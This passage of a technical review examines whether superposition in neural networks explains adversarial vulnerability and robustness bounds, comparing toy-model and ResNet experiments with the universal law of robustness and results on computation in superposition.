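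To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0, 1, 3 or 5. They didn't know these networks' features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with many overlapping features should be harder to rebuild.

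At least one change other than less superposition would lower the error, though they say they can't think of any. Suppose an ordinary network stores 500 features in 500 perpendicular directions, and a robust one stores 50 features in 50 perpendicular directions. Neither uses superposition, but the robust network's representations are easier to rebuild from a few directions. The lower error therefore suggests that robust networks have simpler representations, but it doesn't show that their features overlap less.

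None of these experiments varies the width, so they leave open whether a wider network could become equally robust while keeping everything.

### Which features the network gives up

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a preprint on how adversarial training lowers the number of features per dimension, uses the same toy network. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones. Elimadi chose this range because the effect is consistent there. Both kinds of network drop most features when sparsity is lower, and both keep every feature when it is much higher.

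In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which are useful on clean inputs but which small perturbations can destroy.

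The chosen strengths make this outcome almost inevitable. The perturbation is 10% as long as the average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. Under the paper's recipe for generating data, the perturbation has a length of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so on a typical input the attacker could erase every active weak feature at once. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the loss, because the loss is a squared error, and dropping a strong feature adds 900 times as much. The experiment shows that a network under attack drops features it can't protect, but not which features it would keep if their strengths were similar, or whether extra width would let it keep more of them.

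After dropping 70 features, the network still has 30 in 20 dimensions, so it still uses superposition. Features per dimension fall from 5 to 1.5, and √(F/m) falls from 2.24 to 1.22.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept, but the printed formula can't support this claim because it compares hidden dimensions rather than features. It uses WWᵀ, where W is the 20 × 100 matrix that maps features to hidden dimensions, so the result is 20 × 20. Comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The code may have used the correct matrix, since the text refers to the columns of W, which correspond to features.

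Elimadi rescales W before measuring interference, which may cause a further problem even with the correct matrix. If the rescaling stretches every feature's direction to length 1, a dropped feature's tiny leftover direction, which may be little more than noise, counts as much as the direction of a feature the model kept. The number of dropped features doesn't depend on this calculation.

### Adversarial training at different widths

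Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, varied network width and task difficulty together with adversarial training. This is the most direct test of whether a network's response to adversarial training depends on its capacity.

To count a network's features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and added up how strongly each of its learned features was active over 10,000 test images. Dividing by the total gives each feature a share sᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is

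exp( −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …) )

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one feature has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the count is only 2.56, because the three weaker features contribute less.

Bereska and colleagues divide the number of effective features by the number of neurons, or by the number of channels in convolutional layers, and define superposition as a ratio above 1. They checked the method on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights.

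For the main experiments, they trained three kinds of network against PGD:

- fully connected networks, including some with a single hidden layer of 8, 32, 128 or 512 neurons
- convolutional networks, including some with a single layer of 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters
- ResNet-18 networks at a quarter, half, one and two times a base width

The researchers trained the first two kinds of network on MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing that is harder to classify. They varied the difficulty by using between two and ten of the classes. They trained the ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each network, they measured how the number of effective features changed, compared with ordinary training, as the training perturbations grew.

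Whether adversarial training increased or reduced the number of effective features depended on the task and the network's width. With two classes, the number increased, at most doubling. With ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%, and the reductions were larger for clothing than for digits. Among the single-layer networks trained on digits, those with 8 neurons or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes.

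In the ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the later layers rose up to fourfold. At a quarter of the width, the later layers' gain disappeared and the early layers' loss shrank. Averaged over the whole network, wider ResNets gained more features, although this trend is based on only four widths. The average weights each layer by its parameter count, so it mostly reflects the last stage, which has about three quarters of a ResNet-18's parameters.

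Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, a narrow network with a hard task becomes robust by representing fewer features. In the abundance regime, a wide network with an easy task represents more features, which they suggest may serve as defences. Some results don't fit neatly into either regime. With three classes, mild adversarial training often added features and stronger training removed them. Some fully connected networks also had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

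Results in the scarcity regime fit the superposition account and the toy experiments, in which networks of fixed width dropped features, but results in the abundance regime do not. If networks became robust by reducing superposition, adversarial training should lower the number of features per neuron at every width. The number of neurons doesn't change during training, so when the number of effective features doubles, the number per neuron doubles too. By this measure, the wide networks became more robust even though their number of features per neuron increased.

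The finding could also reconcile two results for ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis inferred less superposition in robust networks, while Bereska and colleagues counted more effective features in the later layers. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has only ten. ResNet-18 could be in the scarcity regime on ImageNet and in the abundance regime on CIFAR-10. Nobody has applied both measures to the same networks, so this remains a guess.

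### What a defender of the account could reply

More features don't necessarily mean more interference. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 50 effective features to 100, all 100 can still have perpendicular directions. The main results give each feature count relative to the ordinary network, so they don't show whether any layer had more than one effective feature per neuron.

In the layers with the largest gains, the ordinary network seems to have had spare capacity. Each autoencoder had four times as many learned features as the layer had neurons, so the measure can't exceed four effective features per neuron. A layer whose measure rose fourfold must therefore have started with at most one effective feature per neuron, which the paper defines as no superposition. But the same layer may have ended above one, so superposition may still have increased.

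The count also doesn't measure the angles between features, which determine how much an attacker can gain from them. Two layers with the same number of effective features can therefore have very different amounts of interference. The count can also rise when a network adds no features. In the four-feature example, making the features' shares equal raises it from 2.56 to 4.

The autoencoders may also distort the feature counts. Bereska and colleagues warn that autoencoders can split one feature into several or invent features that the network doesn't use, and they recommend comparing counts instead of reading them as absolute numbers. But comparisons can also mislead if adversarial training changes the overall size of the activations, because the same sparsity penalty then becomes effectively weaker or stronger. In Bereska and colleagues' own tests, a weak penalty inflated the count. Gorton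 and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to avoid such effects, but Bereska and colleagues don't mention doing this.

The choice of images also matters, because Bereska and colleagues pooled counts from clean and adversarial images when they calculated the trends. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 experiments, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images did. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the attacked images rather than from a change in the network. It is hard to say how much, because the gap between clean and adversarial counts varied widely between networks.

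The reply about spare room also creates a problem for the account. Ordinarily trained ResNets are very easy to fool, but if their later layers had at most one effective feature per neuron, a shortage of dimensions in those layers can't be the cause. A shortage in the early layers, where adversarial training did remove features, is also a poor explanation. The shortage should be worse in a narrower network, so adversarial training should remove more of the early layers' features there, but at a quarter of the width it removed fewer.

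## Does superposition explain the theoretical bounds?

Superposition doesn't explain the universal law of robustness. The law applies to some models without superposition, and some networks with superposition are vulnerable to adversarial examples even though the law doesn't apply to them. But the formulas look alike, and the superposition argument reproduces one of the noise-free bounds, the minimum width for fitting a training set robustly.

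### What an explanation would have to do

Both accounts imply that a larger network can be more robust, but even very different theories could both imply this. To explain a bound, the superposition account would have to yield the bound's formula, written in the same quantities or in others determined by them. It would also have to stop predicting vulnerability where the bound stops applying, for example when training ends before the model fits any noise.

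| | Universal law | Superposition account |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | n data points, d input dimensions, p parameters | F features, m hidden dimensions |
| Inputs | Isoperimetric | Combinations of features, with few active at a time |
| Label noise | Required | Not required |
| Models | Any model with p parameters of limited size whose output varies smoothly with them | Networks that store features as directions in a hidden layer |
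| Conclusion | A model that fits random labels exactly has L of at least about √(nd/p) | At least one linear readout has a slope of √(F/m) or more |

The law and the superposition estimate put lower limits on different slopes. In the law, the slope is the change in output per unit change in the input, such as the pixels of an image, while in the superposition estimate it is the change in a readout per unit change in the feature strengths.

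Another difference is that the law's bound, √(nd/p), can fail if a model has one parameter with an enormous number of digits, while the estimate √(F/m) holds however many digits the weights have.

Researchers who support the superposition account don't claim to have derived the law. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) divide earlier explanations into two groups in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the first version of their 2026 paper. "Bug" explanations blame flaws in learning or the geometry of high-dimensional decision boundaries, while "feature" explanations hold that attacks exploit patterns in the data that are useful for prediction but fragile. They classify Bubeck and Sellke's work as a bug explanation and object that such work gives statistical bounds without explaining which perturbations succeed.

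"Bug" is an odd label for the law, which covers every setting of the weights, not just those that faulty training produces. The objection itself is fair, because a lower bound on L doesn't reveal the direction in which a function is steep. In a toy classifier, the superposition account does. If W is the matrix that maps inputs to hidden dimensions, and v_A and v_B are the directions of two classes, the best perturbation for turning A into B is proportional to

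Wᵀ(v_B − v_A)

The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero.

Gorton and Lewis don't cite Bubeck and Sellke. They list six facts about adversarial examples that superposition might explain, and the need for larger networks isn't among them. The closest item is the difficulty of adversarial training.

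### Data points as features

The superposition estimate looks most like the conjecture for two-layer networks, L ≥ c√(n/w). If each memorised data point counts as a feature and each neuron as a hidden dimension, then √(F/m) becomes √(n/w). This comparison doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here.

A network with a single linear neuron shows how the two could be connected. Suppose the training set contains 100 inputs, x₁ to x₁₀₀, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Each has a random label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The function

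f(x) = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + y₁₀₀(x₁₀₀ · x)

fits every label, and its slope is √100 = 10. Both formulas also give 10, leaving out the constant c, because 100 data points share one neuron.

An attacker who starts at a positive training point can lower f from 1 to 0 with a perturbation of length 0.1. The perturbation's component along each training point is only 0.01, so the starting point's own term accounts for 0.01 of the fall and the other 99 terms account for 0.99. In the language of superposition, those 99 terms are interference. With one neuron per data point, thresholds can keep each neuron off at all the other points, and both formulas give 1.

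However, we could also say the single neuron represents just one feature, the label. Then F and m are both 1, so √(F/m) is 1, but the slope of f is still 10. The match holds only if data points are features.

In some toy networks they seem to be. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network to reproduce its input, as Elhage and colleagues had done, but on a limited number of examples. The inputs had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so about ten were active in a typical input. They rescaled every input to length 1. The network had only two hidden dimensions, so they could plot everything it stored.

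With small training sets, the directions of the 10,000 features were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. Henighan and colleagues call the stored examples "single data point features" and suggest that a network overfits when it stores them instead of features that generalise. Training examples are well suited to superposition because each input contains only one of them.

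With large training sets, the network represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. With medium-sized sets, there was no clear pattern, and adding data at first increased the test error. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated these results, although his networks needed about 20,000 examples to switch to the pentagon, rather than the original 5,000. In further experiments with two hidden dimensions, he found that the switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set.

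Henighan and colleagues also calculated each training example's share of a dimension, in the same way as for features. In the small training sets, the share was m/n. If the hidden vectors have equal length, the squared inner products of one vector with all of them, including itself, add up to n/m times its squared inner product with itself. The interference estimate for these networks is therefore √(n/m), as the comparison with the two-layer law requires.

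The superposition formula √(F/m) also matches the bound in the universal law if the features are the input coordinates. Bubeck and Sellke come close to their bound with fewer than nd parameters by using a model that projects the d input coordinates onto p/n dimensions. Then F = d and m = p/n, so √(F/m) equals √(nd/p), which is the bound. Both formulas reflect the same geometry, because squeezing many coordinates into fewer dimensions brings inputs closer together, and the rest of the model has to be steeper to tell them apart.

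Compression therefore explains why this model is steep but not why the law holds, because the law also covers models that don't compress their inputs.

### Where the resemblance breaks down

The experiments by Henighan and colleagues are weak evidence about robustness. The researchers didn't attack their networks, and the task has no label noise, since the correct output is the input itself. The networks make errors because two dimensions can't hold 10,000 features.

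Their network also shows why hidden dimensions and neurons aren't interchangeable. It has two linear hidden dimensions but 10,000 ReLU neurons at the output, one for each feature. Adding a final layer to combine those neurons into a single label would give a two-layer network with w = 10,000 and m = 2. For 100 data points, √(n/w) would be 0.1 and √(n/m) would be 7.1.

Even a slope of 7.1 is far too low if the network memorises the data points exactly. Suppose each of the 100 data points has a single active feature, and their hidden vectors form a regular polygon. Neighbouring vectors are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the inner product of two neighbours is 99.8% of a vector's inner product with itself. To output 1 for one data point and 0 for its neighbours, the network has to subtract a threshold and multiply the remaining difference of about 0.2% by about 507. This raises the slope from 7.1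 to about 3,600.

In this arrangement, the slope grows roughly as the 2.5th power of the number of data points, while in the two-layer law it grows as the square root. The estimate √(n/m) is still a valid lower bound on the slope, but it doesn't predict how steep the network will be.

### A model without superposition

A weighted sum of fixed functions gives a cleaner test:

f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x)

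Training adjusts only the weights θ. Let the inputs be random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and let the functions φ be a constant, the 100 coordinates and the 4,950 products of two different coordinates, so p = 5,051. These functions are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two averages to zero over the sphere. Each function has its own hidden dimension, so F = m and there is no superposition.

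If the training set has 5,000 random labels, there are more weights than labels, and some choice of weights will almost certainly fit them all. The universal law applies to this model as long as the weights have a limited size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives

L ≥ √(5,000 × 100 / 5,051), or about 10

while √(F/m) is only 1.

Counting data points as features doesn't help, because 5,000 features fit into 5,051 dimensions without overlap. The estimate would then be √(n/p), again about 1. The formula has the same form as the weaker bound that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved for inputs without isoperimetry.

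The missing factor of √d, which is 10 in this example, comes from isoperimetry. The superposition estimate starts from the feature strengths, so it doesn't include how fast the features change with the input. In this model, rearranging the feature directions in the hidden layer couldn't remove the steepness, because the directions are already perpendicular.

### Vulnerability without label noise

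Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier tests the opposite case. Its labels contain no noise, so the law gives no lower bound on L, but the network was easy to fool when it had several classes per hidden dimension.

A network with one hidden dimension per class avoids the interference. Robustness in this task therefore takes more hidden dimensions, but the number of parameters doesn't have to grow with the number of training examples, n. Under the universal law, by contrast, the number of parameters needed to fit noisy labels smoothly grows in proportion to n.

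The accounts also differ when labels are noisy but training stops before the model fits any noise. The law then gives no lower bound on L, but the network's feature directions can still overlap, and an attacker can exploit that overlap.

The 2025 paper by Stevinson and colleagues also describes a network that is vulnerable to adversarial attacks despite having neither superposition nor label noise. The network adds two whole numbers and outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. It is always right on ordinary inputs. It represents the numbers through sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which it stores in perpendicular directions.

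Each number enters the network as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the sum 0 + 0, a perturbation made of waves at the network's frequencies changed the answer at an ℓ2 length of 0.22, while changing a single entry in the list required a length of 0.97. Training with a robustness guarantee made the network harder to attack, but successful attacks still disturbed the same frequencies. Neither the law nor superposition explains this network's vulnerability.

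### Saving neurons without saving parameters

The law concerns the number of parameters, while the superposition account concerns the number of hidden dimensions. In computation in superposition, a network with fewer neurons than features computes new features from old ones, for example "car" from "wheel" and "window". Research on this shows that a network can use far fewer neurons without a similar reduction in parameters.

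*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either on (1) or off (0). One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this method takes 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

Their construction uses far fewer neurons when there are many features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are on. To find the AND of two particular features, the network averages the neurons that receive both. Some of those neurons also respond to other features, but if only a few features are on at a time, the average is close to the right answer.

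About F^(2/3) neurons are enough for F input features, up to logarithmic factors, even if those features are themselves in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also show that a deep network of width w can simulate a logical circuit of width about w^1.5 by using added layers to correct small errors.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows how to compute F chosen ANDs with about √F neurons, again up to logarithmic factors. The construction assigns each AND a small random set of neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to them. Subtracting a threshold leaves a signal only if both inputs are on. Another layer averages over the set and removes the interference from ANDs whose sets overlap.

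They also prove that no network can do much better. One task is to rearrange F features into a specified order. There are F! possible orders, and a single architecture must be able to produce any of them when given the right parameters. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(F!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million parameters of eight bits each. A single layer connecting 1,520 neurons to 1,520 others has about that many parameters.

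The same reasoning applies to ANDs and gives a minimum of order F log F bits, with or without superposition. Storing F features without computing anything can take as few as about log F neurons. So superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons, but if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters still has to grow at least in proportion to the number of features the network computes. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study of a toy network, therefore restricted the number of neurons and allowed plenty of parameters.

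Adler and Shavit's proof is more like the proof of the universal law than the interference estimate is. Both proofs count how many different functions the parameters can select, and neither count involves overlapping feature directions. Adler and Shavit need a different parameter setting for each possible task, while Bubeck and Sellke need enough functions for one of them to fit random labels smoothly.

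The two accounts can even give opposite results for larger networks, because one counts parameters and the other counts neurons. According to Adler and Shavit, a layer of w neurons can compute at most about w²/log w features. If it computed that many, √(F/m) would be about √(w/log w), which is 10 for 1,000 neurons and 27 for 10,000 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants). Making every layer ten times as wide gives the network about 100 times as many parameters, which lowers the law's bound on L by a factor of ten. But the minimum interference rises if the network fills its new capacity with features.

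Neither paper on computation in superposition studies adversarial attacks. Their guarantees assume that each feature is either on or off and that few are on, while an attacker can turn many features on slightly. Hänni and colleagues use error-correcting layers that might remove some small perturbations. They mention weak evidence of such correction in the language model GPT-2 small, whose outputs barely change when its activations change slightly. But their guarantee for deep networks allows errors on a tiny fraction of inputs, and an attacker could search for those inputs.

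### Deep, narrow networks

Not everyone accepts that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. If narrower layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks vulnerable, a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. In some experiments, including those of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the deep, narrow networks were more robust.

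Defenders reply that a deep, narrow network doesn't necessarily have more superposition. If it learns the same features as the shallow network and has the same total number of neurons, it has the same number of features per neuron. Critics answer that the individual layer is what matters. If a narrow layer has to carry as much information about the input as a wide one, each of its neurons must carry more.

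With equal parameter counts, the deep network has more neurons than the shallow one. For example, ten layers of 100 neurons and forty layers of 50 neurons both have about 100,000 weights, but the first network has 1,000 neurons and the second has 2,000. If the network divides its features among the layers, the deep version has half as many features per neuron, but if every layer has to hold all the features, it has twice as many.

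The superposition account doesn't specify which of these is closer to the truth, so the experiments on depth can't refute it. This also makes it a weaker explanation of the bounds, because it makes no definite prediction about a network's shape at a fixed parameter count.

Another objection is that networks with more features may be more vulnerable simply because attackers have more features to exploit, whether or not the features overlap. But when Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, which is evidence against this objection.

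Critics also questioned the toy experiments' measure of features per dimension, which divides the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden dimensions. In a ReLU classifier without biases, doubling a weight matrix would quadruple this measure without changing any answer. But Elhage and colleagues' toy network uses the same matrix to encode and decode its features, so doubling the matrix would change its outputs. The researchers also used a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, and it gave broadly similar results.

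### The noise-free bounds

The bounds for labels without noise come from several arguments, and superposition is irrelevant to most of them. In the example of two concentric spheres, the network can give each input coordinate its own neurons, so the coordinates don't interfere with each other. A robust network still needs twice as many neurons, because it has to follow a curved boundary more closely.

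The exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues and the VC-dimension bounds for robust memorisation both come from counting the labellings a network must be able to produce. This count does not depend on how the network arranges its features.

Kim and colleagues' width bound, by contrast, requires at least ρ²d neurons in the first hidden layer for some training sets. Here ρ is the perturbation size divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled points.

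We can derive the same bound from superposition by treating each input coordinate as a feature, so that F = d, and each first-layer neuron as a hidden dimension, so that m = w. In at least one case, a perturbation of length ½√(m/F) is enough to stop any decoder from telling whether a feature is on. In Kim and colleagues' example, the network has to tell the origin from points with a single coordinate equal to 1, and the attacker can move each point by ρ/2. The network can be robust only if

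½√(w/d) ≥ ρ/2, which means w ≥ ρ²d

Both arguments assume that w neurons can detect only part of a change to d coordinates, and that the squared lengths of the detectable parts add up to at most w. The superposition argument therefore gives the right formula in the right quantities. Neither argument requires label noise. This comparison, like the data-point comparison, doesn't come from the papers.

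In superposition terms, the bound allows at most 1/ρ² features per dimension. Up to 100 coordinates can share each neuron at ρ = 0.1, but only four can at ρ = 0.5.
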